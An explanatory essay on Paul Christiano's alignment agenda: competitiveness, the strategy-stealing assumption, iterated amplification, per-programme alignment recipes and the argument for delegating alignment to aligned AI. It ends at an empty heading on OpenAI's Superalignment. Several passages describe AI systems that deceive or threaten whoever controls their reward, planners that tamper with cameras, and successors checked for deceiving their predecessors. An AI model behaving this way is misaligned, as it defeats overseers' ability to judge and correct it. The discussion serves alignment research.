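# Keeping alignment competitive with training methods that aligned AI systems themselves invent

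## Why new training methods are a problem for alignment

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their operators want. Most alignment techniques act on training, the stage at which a system acquires its abilities from data and feedback, so a technique that works with one training method may not work with another. Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, set out to align AI that developers could build with the learning methods they already had. This aim is limited because learning methods change, and AI systems may eventually devise new ones themselves.

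### Learning methods and the techniques that fit them

A learning method is a way of producing a capable system, and it consists of a kind of model, a training signal and a procedure that adjusts the model. One example is gradient descent on human feedback, which chatbot developers commonly use. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The training signal is a score from a second network. People pick the better answer from each of a set of pairs, and the second network learns to predict their choices so that it can score any new answer. The adjusting procedure calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the average score, then moves every weight a little in the direction that raises it. If θ stands for the weights, R(θ) for the average score and η for a small step size, each step replaces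 θ with θ + η∇R(θ), where ∇R(θ) is the list of slopes, one per weight. (Strictly, this is gradient ascent on the score, which is equivalent to gradient descent on its negative.) Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

An alignment technique usually targets one of these components. For instance, helping people judge answers more carefully improves the training signal. But suppose a developer adds a planner that searches through thousands of possible action sequences, using another model to predict what cameras and sensors would record after each one. People now rate these predicted recordings instead of answers. The search will pick the plan whose predicted recordings look best, which may be one that tampers with the cameras. More careful rating doesn't help much, because the tampering may never show in the recordings, so someone has to address search as a separate problem.

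In *Scalable AI control*, an early Arbital essay in which "control" is his older word for alignment, Christiano argued that AI does not advance along a single scale of capability, so one can ask whether a technique will keep working only with a particular kind of progress in mind. Some techniques break under foreseeable progress. If the user of a learning system has a button that dispenses reward, the system should learn to carry out requests for as long as the user can tell good work from bad. Once the system is much better at planning parties than the user, it has to produce the plan that looks good to the user, which may not be the good plan. It also has a reason to deceive or threaten whoever holds the button. A car that learns by copying a human driver has a different problem. However good its learning system, it picks up the human delay of some hundreds of milliseconds before reacting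 to brake lights, so it falls behind cars that learn from a stated goal such as a quick, smooth ride without crashes.

Faster computers and better optimisation are enough to cause both failures. Christiano mentioned techniques that might cope with "completely unanticipated developments", but he left them for later because he thought foreseeable progress was a hard enough problem for the time being.

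### Aligned and competitive

The word "aligned" has several meanings in the literature. The narrow one used here comes from *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018), which calls an AI system aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its operator likes apples is aligned, even if the operator prefers oranges. Christiano notes that an aligned assistant can also make the mistake of building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Better knowledge would make that mistake less likely without making the assistant more aligned.

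Christiano also conceded that the definition is very imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a neural network. He thought it was a mistake to equate a system's motive with the objective its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but few people would say that is what humans are trying to achieve. He found "what the operator wants" even more problematic.

Christiano wants aligned AI systems to be competitive as well. A system is competitive if it is nearly as capable, and nearly as cheap to build and run, as the best unaligned system possible at the time. *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), a set of lecture slides, takes an AI system that might work well but might be unaligned as a benchmark, then looks for an "aligned analog" built from the same ingredients. The analog must remain aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark as those ingredients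 improve. The slides call this a "different problem for each possible AI". This matters for new training methods because solving the problem for one benchmark does not solve it for the next, unless the two have enough in common.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides competitiveness into two parts. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could carry out the training procedure without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. A proposal can meet one condition without meeting the other. Training an agent in a rich simulated world that rewards honesty and cooperation might produce a very capable system but take so many resources that the team loses its lead, while a procedure that needs few resources might produce a system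 that nobody has much use for.

The aligned version's overhead, often called the alignment tax, is the extra work, computation or lost performance relative to the benchmark. In an essay on Arbital, Christiano wrote that he would be very happy with a technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy, or one that took a constant amount of work to apply to each new problem. He worried about techniques that can keep up with progress only if someone has a new insight or does an unknown and possibly large amount of further research. This second kind of overhead may matter most for a new learning method, because the aligned version might take years to find even if it needs little extra computation to run.

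Alignment needs to be competitive because developers choose which system to build. Christiano predicts in his slides that if the aligned version is much weaker or more expensive, developers will have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, and unaligned AI will grow in influence. Holding everyone to the worse product then becomes a legal and political problem, which is harder the further the aligned version lags behind. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP podcast, Christiano said that unaligned systems can be useful for a long time, like an employee who cares only about the next performance review and therefore does mostly good work. Giving them up would be expensive. He expected people warned of a general risk, with no clear remedy, to reply that if they held back, "someone else will do it even worse than us".

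In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith uses a weaker definition of success that does not require safe developers to keep pace with extremely incautious ones. He also leaves open giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI for safety. This definition is reasonable, but it relies partly on other means of restraining incautious developers. Christiano uses a stricter standard to try to minimize that reliance.

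### Copying what an unaligned system does

A more formal part of Christiano's case for competitiveness is the strategy-stealing assumption, named after an argument in game theory that in certain symmetric games the first player can use any winning strategy the second might have. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) wrote that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence useful for many different goals. If an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people with aligned AI control the other 99%, those people could split into 99 coalitions of the AI's size, each copy its strategy, and expect to end up with about 99% of the influence. Wei Dai objected in a comment on the post that this is more a goal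 than an assumption, since somebody has to do the work that would make it true. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments, and agreed that the research goal of making it true would benefit from a better name.

The premise fails if only unaligned systems can use the best learning method. People with aligned AI might then know exactly what their rival was doing but be unable to copy it, since that would mean building an unaligned system of their own. They could lose even a large head start. If they began with 99% of all resources and grew them by half every year, while the unaligned systems used the better method to double theirs, the two sides would have equal resources after about sixteen years. A one-off loss is much less serious. If the people with aligned AI lost a tenth of their resources at the outset and then grew as fast as their rival, they would keep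 almost 99% of the total indefinitely. Overhead is therefore most damaging when it compounds, and being shut out of the best method for as long as it remains the best could well have that effect. The majority could use its position to shut the unaligned systems down, but it would then be relying on coordination rather than on having an equally good method.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano's best-known attempt at an aligned and competitive method is iterated amplification, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described and tested. It addresses tasks that are too hard for a person to perform or judge, such as setting economic policy. A human expert H breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the current model X answer them, and H combines the replies into an answer. The paper calls this team of H and several copies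 of X Amplifyᴴ(X). Training X to predict the team's answers improves X, which in turn improves the team, and the process repeats. At the start X answers at random and H does all the work; later H mostly coordinates. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of H would have said. No one writes down a separate measure of a good answer, because the goal is implicit in how H combines the replies.

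Christiano and colleagues measured amplification's overhead on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, by comparing it with ordinary training on the correct answers. Amplification learned all five. It took modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, since the team had to generate the answers for the model to learn from. They ran that part on a parallel machine, which kept the elapsed time the same. Amplification needed only tens of thousands of worked examples from the expert showing how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-coded algorithm stood in for the human throughout, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks. Hubinger points out that if some of those tasks depend on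 flashes of insight that no division into subquestions can reproduce, amplification will not be performance competitive on them, however little computation it uses.

Amplification would work fairly well with a new learning method that still learns from examples or scores, because it replaces the source of the training signal without changing the model or the procedure that adjusts it. The 2018 experiments used it to supply answers for imitation, but the same team of a human and copies of the model could instead define a reward for a system that learns by trial and error. The approach does have limits. In 2017 slides on an earlier scheme of the same family, Christiano noted that more work was needed to extend it beyond model-free reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error learning without an explicit model of the surroundings.

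A good training signal does not guarantee that the resulting system has the intended motives, so the versions of amplification that Hubinger examined also have a human, helped by the model, inspect the new model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. These checks depend on transparency tools, which are ways of reading what a network computes. If training does not produce models transparent enough to inspect, they may rarely pass the checks, making the procedure impractical. A new kind of model could cause this problem even if it used exactly the same training signal as the old one.

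### Methods that nobody has invented

Christiano told Filan that he expected AI systems, rather than people, to eventually drive most further progress in AI. He also doubted that anyone had a long-term strategy for building a sequence of ever more competent aligned systems. The plans he knew of covered the near term, in the hope that experience would show how to adapt. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which its alignment team wrote for other researchers, similarly says that any future in which alignment work matters will already have been "radically transformed by AI development".

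A researcher who takes this seriously could look for a recipe, a general procedure for turning the products of any research programme into an aligned and competitive system. Or they could work only on existing methods and rely on the delegation argument that aligned AI systems will align their own successors. The choice depends on whether alignment research must prepare now for learning methods that nobody has invented yet, including some that AI systems will invent.

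## What it would mean to align a method nobody has invented

Researchers preparing for unknown learning methods need a goal specific enough that they can tell whether they have met it. Christiano aimed to shrink the gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can serve other values. The gap would be large if developers could build a superb profit-maximiser but only a mediocre helper, however impressive the helper looked on its own. He called a technique scalable if it keeps working, and preferably works better, as AI systems become more capable.

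Measuring the gap takes care because some goals are easier than others for any system. Filling a warehouse with paperclips, for example, is easier than making a city flourish. To account for this, Christiano proposed comparing systems on subgoals that almost every aim requires, such as gaining resources and staying secure. An aligned system meets the target if it can secure resources for its operators about as well as an unaligned one could secure them for itself. He thought success on these subgoals alone would be pretty good news, since in most catastrophic scenarios AI systems fail to pursue them on people's behalf.

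### Which kind of progress

An alignment technique is scalable only relative to some kind of progress in AI, and Christiano's essay implies three levels of difficulty. The easiest is to align present methods. The next is to find techniques that keep working after foreseeable improvements, such as faster computers, better optimisers and richer families of models that are easier to train. The hardest is to find a technique that also works for methods nobody anticipates. Christiano placed AI techniques that exist but are still impractical, and concrete abilities that future systems might attain, between the last two levels.

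Foreseeable improvements are convenient to study because a researcher can take them to the limit. Better reinforcement learning will earn higher scores, for instance, so the researcher can imagine a system that always picks the output with the highest possible score and ask whether the alignment technique would still work. Christiano admitted this exercise assumes that reinforcement learning, broadly understood, will stay dominant, which he thought plausible but unlikely, and that nobody will get better at designing rewards, which he thought implausible. He wasn't forecasting either one, just as an engineer working on the safety of a future car can imagine it without safety precautions to find out what it needs, even though the finished car will surely include every reasonable one.

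*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies a similar test. It treats a solution as unsatisfactory if it depends on the system never learning some discoverable fact or never thinking of a particular strategy.

Christiano's reward button and his car that copies a human driver both fail under foreseeable improvements. The button loses alignment because, as the learner improves, it gets better at guarding its own supply of reward but no better at serving the user. The user must then accept poorer service or keep doing new alignment work. The car stays roughly as aligned as before but stops being competitive.

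In *Research directions in AI control*, another of his essays on Arbital, Christiano nonetheless described imitation as especially promising for a scalable technique, with many problems still unsolved. In iterated amplification, the model imitates a team that should improve along with it, which suggests how imitation might scale.

Nobody can take an unanticipated method to its limit in this way. One alternative is to describe the target without mentioning a method. Christiano had earlier posed the "steering problem", which is to write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with human-level cognitive abilities, given black-box access to those abilities. He continued to recommend the problem but found it imprecise, and the black box may not match the abilities that developers end up with. Researchers who work on present systems at least have something exact to study.

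One objection from history is that present systems can be the wrong ones to align. In the era of expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists, a researcher with Christiano's priorities would have tried to align those, and the work would do little good today. Christiano answered this in *A possible stance for AI control research*, also on Arbital. He wrote that research on aligning expert systems still sounded pretty good to him. He argued that even a pessimist at the time should have given rule-based AI about a 10% chance of scaling far past human level, which is enough to matter a great deal. The alternative was to start on abstract questions ten years earlier, and he thought later researchers could make up the lost time without much trouble.

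In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a 2019 interview by AI Impacts, Christiano said that aligning expert systems would seem to involve much of the same reasoning as aligning learning systems. He also expected future methods to share subproblems with present ones, though he doubted that the final algorithms would look alike. This guess is hard to check without a large body of alignment work on expert systems whose later usefulness could be traced. If he is right, work on aligning present methods gives researchers a partial start on aligning unknown ones.

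### A recipe for each research programme

Christiano had to be more precise about what he wanted from future methods in an exchange with Wei Dai, in the comments under a post by Jessica Taylor, the MIRI agenda's first author. Her post described a long disagreement between some MIRI researchers, who favoured developing principled AI from theories similar to Bayesian probability, and Christiano, who wanted to align whatever messy system gradient descent or brute-force search produced.

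In Taylor's explanation of Christiano's approach, safety researchers are a small fraction of all AI researchers, so they are unlikely to discover the most capable methods themselves. An aligned system will therefore lag badly unless it uses the best existing technology. The researcher's job is to look at a competent unaligned system, ask why it is competent, and then either build an aligned system that is competent for the same reason or find a fundamental obstruction to doing so. For example, if the unaligned system is competent because gradient descent finds weights that score well on some proxy for competence, the aligned system should work because gradient descent finds weights that score well on a proxy for competence and alignment together.

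In the comments, Christiano described his goal as a transformation from arbitrary AI to aligned AI with O(1) work, meaning an amount of work that stays below a fixed limit however large the problem gets. Dai asked whether he meant a transformation T such that, for any AI system A, T(A) is aligned and as efficient as A, and applying T takes O(1) work. If so, Dai thought T obviously does not exist. He gave no argument, but one possible argument is that in some finished systems the goal and the know-how may be so tangled together that redirecting the system is no easier than building a new one.

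Christiano replied that he wanted something weaker, a recipe for each research programme that might yield powerful AI. One such programme looks for better deep-learning models and optimisation algorithms, then runs them on ever larger hardware. A recipe would turn the programme's intermediate products (the hardware, the class of models, the optimisers) into an aligned system that can compete with whatever the programme itself produces. He also withdrew O(1) as too strong. Ideally, the extra effort would be sublinear in the effort put into the programme, meaning that it grows more slowly.

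The two versions differ in the order of their quantifiers. Dai's T is a single procedure for every system A (∃T ∀A), while Christiano's recipe R can vary with the programme P (∀P ∃R). Christiano suspected that some programmes have no recipe, so he did not expect even this version to hold for every P. The starting material also differs, because someone applying T has to repair a finished system, while someone following a recipe has only the parts and can still choose, for instance, a different training signal.

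Taylor was still somewhat optimistic about the approach, but thought that if it was doomed, the likely cause was "a kind of 'universal quantifier'" in it. The approach has to turn arbitrary unaligned systems into competitive aligned ones, which is far harder than finding one good AI system. The requirement to be competitive narrows this difference somewhat, because even a researcher who wants just one good system has to keep track of everyone else's methods.

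How far researchers can prepare to align a method nobody has invented depends largely on whether it belongs to a known programme. An alignment recipe for deep learning can cover optimisers nobody has designed yet, because they will do the same job as today's. If the programme is unknown, researchers don't know what the recipe would have to handle. They can't write it in advance, but they can hope to find ideas that make it quicker to write once the programme exists.

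Taylor later looked at how far one recipe stretches. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017) is about ALBA, the forerunner of amplification in Christiano's slides. ALBA can reproduce abilities that come from learning with feedback, such as recognising objects. Taylor named three kinds of powerful AI that it would miss:

- a system with the organisation of a human brain, if nobody can fully explain the brain's intelligence as learning
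- the product of natural selection in one large world that loses efficiency when divided into smaller ones
- a system that reasons according to principles of reasoning which people have come to understand.

Christiano agreed that AI has many drivers other than learning, but he considered learning the dominant component of powerful AI and a much harder safety problem than the other techniques under discussion. Whenever he tried to analyse the alternatives, he got stuck on learning. If he was right, a recipe for aligning learning would solve much of the alignment problem for evolved or brain-like systems too. The support for his view is mainly his own experience with these analyses.

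### How the extra work grows

Suppose a programme has taken E person-years of research and its aligned version takes a further c(E). The overhead is c(E)/E. As E grows, the overhead shrinks towards zero if c(E) is constant or otherwise sublinear, and stays the same if c(E) is linear. The table shows how the overhead changes for three programmes that each start at 10%, as E grows from 100 to 10,000.

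| How the extra work grows | Extra work at 100 person-years | Extra work at 10,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: always 10 | 10 (10%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| Square root: √E | 10 (10%) | 100 (1%) |
| Linear: E/10 | 10 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |

At 100 person-years the three are indistinguishable. A researcher who has aligned one small programme therefore needs to see the effort required at several sizes to know how it will grow.

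A linear overhead can be smaller than a sublinear one. At the larger size, a linear overhead of 0.1% comes to only 10 person-years, a tenth of the square-root overhead, and it stays smaller until the programme reaches a million person-years. The technique that makes future systems 1% harder to deploy, which Christiano said he would be happy with, also has a linear overhead. In the same essay, he objected to extra work that is large relative to the total quantity of AI research. A linear overhead is the same fraction of that total at any size, so his objection applies only if the fraction is large.

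Extra research is also different from extra computation. In the toy experiments on amplification, the aligned version needed about twice as much computation per question. If that factor held at larger scales, the scheme would have a linear computational overhead of about 100%, even if the research to set it up were needed only once.

When another commenter said that safety and performance would trade off strongly, Christiano asked how strongly. He saw no obvious reason why aligned systems should take around 100% more work rather than 1%, and he allowed that the overhead of running them might be anywhere from 0.1% to 1,000%. He had seen no strong argument for linear overhead and guessed that it was sublinear, but called both positions quite plausible. Dai leaned the other way because he expected aligned systems to be more complex, which would add work in design, coding, maintenance and security.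 Developers would also have to take care not to lose a complicated set of values with each new version. Work that recurs with every revision would tend to grow with the programme, so Dai's list is a reason to expect something closer to linear overhead, though neither he nor Christiano had measurements to settle the question.

### When two methods combine

Dai next objected that having a recipe for each of two programmes may not provide one for their combination. Suppose programmes A and B each have a recipe. Developers might still combine products of both into an unaligned system that is more efficient than anything either programme yields alone, and there might be no way to build an aligned system that competes with it without a lot of extra resources. There could also be a recipe for the two together but none for A or for B. Dai suggested that one would have to treat the entire world as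 a single research programme to make a meaningful statement.

The planner that searches for good-looking camera recordings is a simple case. Suppose programme A produces models that predict what a camera will record, and developers can catch errors by comparing the predictions with the actual recordings. Programme B produces search procedures for board games, where the rules determine who has won. Neither programme poses much of an alignment problem on its own. But if developers use B's search to choose real-world actions and A's model to predict the recordings for people to rate, the combined system may favour plans that tamper with the camera.

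Christiano proposed getting A working, then B, then A and B together, prioritizing the combinations that seem most likely to be used. He expected that a researcher who could handle A and B separately could often handle them together, though some interactions would certainly introduce new problems. He added that the plan had little chance of working without new abstractions, presumably concepts that cover many methods at once.

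He needs them because combinations multiply quickly. Ten methods form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. If one pair in ten needed fresh research, the pairs alone would create four or five new problems, and each new method would add more. Setting priorities helps only if researchers can guess which combinations developers will choose. This is easier when the developers are human laboratories that publish their plans than when they are AI systems that devise their own methods. Dai separately asked what an aligned AI should do if its rivals adopted components that fit no alignment scheme. Recipes may still be possible, but a list of solved programmes gives less assurance than its length suggests.

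### What would count as proof of failure

Christiano wanted a definite answer for each programme. A negative answer would also be useful, since developers could then treat that programme with care. In the notation above, let c(E) be the least extra effort with which any recipe produces an aligned, competitive system. A proof that the programme cannot be aligned with little extra effort would show that c(E) is at least kE for some sizeable fraction k, however large E becomes, or that no recipe exists, however much effort is spent. Failed attempts don't establish this, because each one rules out only a single recipe. Taylor's difficulty with positive results, that they require a claim about all cases, therefore applies to negative results too. Christiano has warned that it is hard to be right in claiming that a problem can't be solved, because the claim must cover every way someone might solve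 it.

He was nonetheless hopeful of getting an answer. Taylor traced this hope to an intuition from his technical research that almost every problem is either tractable or impossible for a good reason. Her example was a program that learns to predict Y from X. Statisticians can guarantee good predictions if the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, but not if the two sets are clearly different, because two models may agree on all the training data and disagree arbitrarily on the test data. This obstacle shows exactly what is missing, which is information about which model will do better on the test data.

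Christiano described the same pattern in algorithm problems when he talked to AI Impacts. He said many are impossible, and people can solve a lot of the rest within a year, ten years or a hundred. His example of an exception was factoring large numbers, where researchers keep getting a bit better without clearly solving the problem or proving it impossible. He thought messier problems were more likely to progress this way.

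Dai argued that efficient aligned systems almost certainly exist in the space of possible minds, so researchers are unlikely to find a fundamental reason why nobody can build them. He thought aligned systems would probably take far more resources to build, for many messy reasons, and that any impossibility result would cover only a tiny part of the space of designs.

Recent formal results fit that last prediction fairly well. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) models alignment as a process in which rational agents communicate until they agree about a set of tasks. They can reach agreement with probability as close to certainty as one likes, but the communication required can grow exponentially with the number of tasks, the number of agents and the size of the task space. The paper also proves a lower bound showing that no procedure can avoid this much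 communication when there are exponentially many distinct tasks. The bound applies to agreement on all of those tasks, but an AI system can try to do what its operators want without having settled every task with them in advance. The bound also measures communication rather than research effort, so it does not show whether deep learning, say, has a sublinear recipe.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) examines a narrower subject, the combination of further training and filters that developers apply to deployed language models. The training it considers preserves "support", the set of outputs that have some chance of appearing, so it can make a harmful output rarer but not impossible. The filters have limited computing power. The limits of these two techniques are a reason for developers not to rely on them alone, but they don't show whether some other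 technique would do better.

Taylor described a less formal kind of evidence. Researchers might spend up to a decade making aligned versions of many algorithms and find each time that the aligned version was weaker because it left out some source of the original's power. They would study and align that source, then find another one missing. If they also had good reasons to think this would never end, she would consider it close to a fundamental obstruction. Another commenter objected that nobody yet knew what an "aligned version" of an algorithm was, so nobody could tell success from failure. Taylor answered that researchers would notice if they kept failing to make the idea precise, and that they could measure progress on a series of increasingly complex toy problems.

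The candidate that most worried Christiano in the exchange combined learning and search. A network learns to predict how highly a person would rate a translation, and a search procedure picks the translation with the highest predicted rating. The system does useful work by optimising over a model of a human, and Christiano could not see how to get the same work from an aligned version. He thought this might be an insurmountable obstruction to his most ambitious goal, and might even yield a tight argument that overhead must be linear. He noted that earlier obstructions had come to seem surmountable, but that eventually one might not.

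Dai pointed out that even if a proof about one programme were sound, people who need convincing would assume that there was some other way to build a competitive aligned system. Christiano thought it would be enough for them to accept that this programme was dangerous, since they could then switch to another or agree that it called for other precautions. He also told AI Impacts that a clear argument that trial and error will fail gives people much more to act on than a suspicion that it might. A proof that no perfectly scalable mechanism exists would worry him less, because developers might still manage to align nearly every system they build. He would want to know how large the remaining gap was.

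## The argument for leaving future methods to aligned AI

Researchers can't write an alignment recipe for a programme that doesn't exist yet. According to the delegation argument, they can leave that work to aligned AI systems. The argument has four premises:

1. People can make AI built by present methods aligned and competitive.
2. Such AI judges and designs successors at least as well as people do.
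3. It wants those successors to be aligned with the same people.
4. It can do the work in time and at small cost.

If all four are true, people need not solve alignment for later methods in advance.

### What each premise contributes

Delegation has to start with an aligned system, since an unaligned one could use the work to build successors that serve its own goals. The system must also be competitive. If it is much weaker than its unaligned rivals, they will probably invent the important new methods, and it will have to align methods it could not have invented itself.

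An aligned assistant with good motives can still build an unaligned AI by mistake, so the argument depends on the assistant having good judgment too. It has to be at least as good as human researchers at assessing and designing successors, because people would otherwise do that work. If it is, the main advantage people have is that they can start earlier.

The argument has to assume separately that the AI wants its successors to be aligned. Its operators presumably want this, but an AI that is aligned with them might not. If they ask for a faster way to train models and say nothing about the motives of those models, a system that reads instructions narrowly might deliver a fast method that produces models that are very hard to align. Even a system that has served its operators well on every task so far may have no settled view about whom its successors should serve.

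Time and cost matter because other developers may not wait. If rivals start using a new method three months after its discovery and the aligned version takes three years, unaligned systems will be the only ones with the method for 33 months. An aligned version that is ready promptly but costs ten times as much to run would create a similar problem.

The argument also has to hold for each generation of AI systems. Each successor will eventually help build another, perhaps with a new method, so it must meet the same conditions as the system before it. Small errors could build up from one generation to the next.

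### An agent that weighs its own successor

Christiano set out much of this reasoning in an Arbital essay, *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* page lists an earlier version, *Stable self-improvement as a research problem*, and dates it 17 November 2014. As Christiano understood it, MIRI was then mainly trying to design an agent that pursues a goal, is willing to modify itself, and will almost certainly still pursue that goal afterwards.

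The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can't prove the general claim that everything it proves is true. An agent that acts only on proofs therefore can't approve a successor simply because the successor will also act only on proofs.

Christiano agreed that this raised open philosophical questions, but he doubted that they were especially important for AI safety. Humans don't take it as an axiom that their own reasoning is sound. They trust themselves as far as experience warrants. He thought an agent should treat its own judgment much like the views of wise peers, as evidence that new considerations can outweigh.

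Suppose, then, that an agent A shares our values, which a utility function U represents, and estimates any quantity as accurately as we do. A is deciding whether to create a new agent B. It should do so if

E[U | B exists] > E[U | B does not exist],

where E is A's expectation. Christiano's point is that the expected value of U, given that B exists, is just another quantity for A to estimate. If A is as good at estimation as people are, it won't predictably overrate or underrate B.

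For example, suppose carrying on without B is worth 100, an aligned B would raise this to 110, and an unaligned B would reduce it to zero. A should create B only if the chance that B is aligned exceeds 100/110, or about 91%. If A shares our values and is as good as we are at making estimates, it will set the same threshold we would, and will judge about as well as we would whether B meets it.

Christiano assumed good judgment and shared values at the outset and argued from there, so the essay doesn't show how to get them. "Shares our values" is also a stronger condition than "aligned" in Christiano's narrow sense. A narrowly aligned agent would have to predict what its operators would think of B, or ask them. Asking works well only if the operators can understand the choice.

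One objection is that people might leave some valid pattern of reasoning out of the first AI. That AI would treat the pattern as a mistake and design successors that also reject it, making the omission permanent. Christiano was sceptical, because an agent that wants to predict the world accurately tends to adopt whatever reasoning leads to correct predictions. This reply is convincing for arithmetic or physics, but less so for moral reasoning, where there may be no prediction to check.

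Another objection is that AI may not reach human level at everything at once. A system specialised in mathematics and programming could be doing most AI design before it can judge risks as well as a person. Christiano accepted that abilities would be uneven. He still thought that a system that understood why its design made it effective would probably be able to understand why it was motivated to do the right things, especially if it wanted to know and had people to explain.

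### Tens of changes, not billions

A well-calibrated agent that shares our values will be as cautious as we would want, so Christiano did not worry much about recklessness. He spent longer on the possibility that the agent would be too cautious to keep up. In the example above, if an aligned B would add only 1% instead of 10%, A would need to be about 99% sure that B is aligned. If such confidence is hard to reach, careful developers will have to reject many improvements while less careful rivals adopt them and let their systems' values change. Work done in advance might save the careful developers some time.

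Christiano answered that this problem, too, can be left to AI, because a system that reasons at human level can also assess and engineer reliable systems at human level. The remaining question is how much more useful the work is if people do it now instead of when someone needs it. He guessed that the difference was small, partly because of simple arithmetic.

Ten successive improvements of 30% multiply efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8. By then, AI systems would be so much better at design that they would have made the earlier work obsolete. He therefore thought people who talked about an AI surviving "billions" of changes were misleading themselves, because even in the most extreme case the relevant number was in the tens. A one-in-a-thousand risk of failure per change comes to about 1% over ten changes, but makes failure practically certain over a billion.

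A 30% gain is a lot for one change in machine learning. The table shows how many changes it would take to reach various total improvements if each gave a smaller gain.

| Gain per change | Changes for 10× | Changes for 100× | Changes for 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 10% | 25 | 49 | 73 |
| 3% | 78 | 156 | 234 |
| 1% | 232 | 463 | 695 |

Even with gains of 1%, the total stays in the hundreds. Developers could also combine small improvements and wait to deploy them until they add up to 30%. Deploying each improvement immediately would have let them work at between 1 and 1.3 times their old speed in the meantime, so waiting slows them by at most 1 − 1/1.3, or about 23%. Christiano put the loss at less than 25% and probably much less. If each unit of research raises speed by the same percentage, the average loss is about 12%.

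This calculation leaves out the time spent checking each package. Ten month-long checks would add ten months, and each month of delay means more lost research once the systems work 13 times as fast. Christiano expected checking to be fairly easy, partly because earlier versions could watch their successors. The reply to reckless rivals depends more on that expectation than on the arithmetic.

The value of advance work then depends on the delay it saves. Suppose 100 people spend ten years on a problem that a later automated workforce, equivalent to 10,000 human researchers, could solve with the same total effort. If the work divides up easily, the automated workforce needs about five weeks. The decade of advance work is worthwhile if a five-week delay would be very dangerous, but mostly wasted if developers can safely wait.

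### What one critic accepted

Benya Fallenstein, who studied self-improvement at MIRI, found the essay largely persuasive. In a reply, *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Fallenstein described a version that seemed to have a good chance of working. People build a first agent that shares their values and reasons as well as they do. It makes ten or twenty improvements of about 30% each, for a total gain of about 13 or 190 times. Each agent keeps running and checks the next for mistakes in reasoning and thoughts of deceiving its predecessor. If it finds a fault, people or earlier agents can shut the new agent down and correct it. The final agent then works out a way of reasoning reliable enough for much longer and more radical self-improvement.

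Fallenstein added a condition that Christiano had not mentioned, which is that the first agent needs a clean design that its makers understand conceptually. Otherwise, the watching versions can't be confident that they see everything that matters. This condition is hard to meet for neural networks, whose abilities come from training rather than a written design.

Fallenstein mainly doubted whether researchers could get such an agent in the first place. They can test it on many problems, but they can't run a hundred episodes of rapid self-improvement and count how many go well. The agent might reason well in every test but badly in a situation that only its smarter successors would create. Fallenstein noted that people have long experience of how other humans cope with unfamiliar surroundings, but no such experience with a new kind of mind. Success therefore depends mostly on aligning present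 methods, the problem Christiano had chosen to work on.

### A smaller delegate

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed a more modest goal in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). His minimal viable product, meaning the simplest one that is still useful, is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He reasoned that people can solve only a small share of all possible problems, and that building such a system might be among those they can solve even if finding a permanent solution to alignment is not.

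Such a system would have to be more capable than the AI of 2022, but not smarter than the best human researchers. It could work faster than they do and try many ideas in parallel. Leike thought a shortage of talented people was the main obstacle to alignment research, and automation would let organisations use computing power to make progress instead. The system would not need access to the internet or the outside world. It also would not have to tell its operators everything it knew, as long as it sometimes told them something helpful. He expected people, perhaps with AI assistance, to be able to recognise a good alignment proposal, though this is harder to guarantee than it may sound.

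Leike and Christiano had different delegates in mind. In his 2014 essay, Christiano imagined a general reasoner that shared human values, and iterated amplification was meant to produce systems that would stay aligned as their learning improved, ideally without limit. Leike wanted a roughly human-level research agent that could help align the next generation, and the process would then repeat. Because this agent has a narrow job, people can supervise it closely and decide for themselves whether to use its work. It may not even need to strongly want aligned successors if it does honest research and its supervisors do want them.

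An alignment scheme that scaled indefinitely would, if it worked, solve the problem for every system within its scope. Building a research agent is a lower bar, but the agent has to make new progress for each generation of systems, so the argument depends more heavily on whether it can do so in time. A system that helps with alignment research may also be good at speeding up AI research in general. Leike recognised this risk, but thought general AI research would become automated anyway.

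A researcher commenting on the post called AI help with alignment a major reason their own work might not matter in the long run, but still saw many ways delegation could fail. They thought ensuring that early AI systems do good alignment research was about as important as doing the research oneself. The two goals overlap, since people can learn how to automate a task by doing a lot of it themselves. So even people who accept most of the delegation argument can have reasons to study future methods now.

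### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

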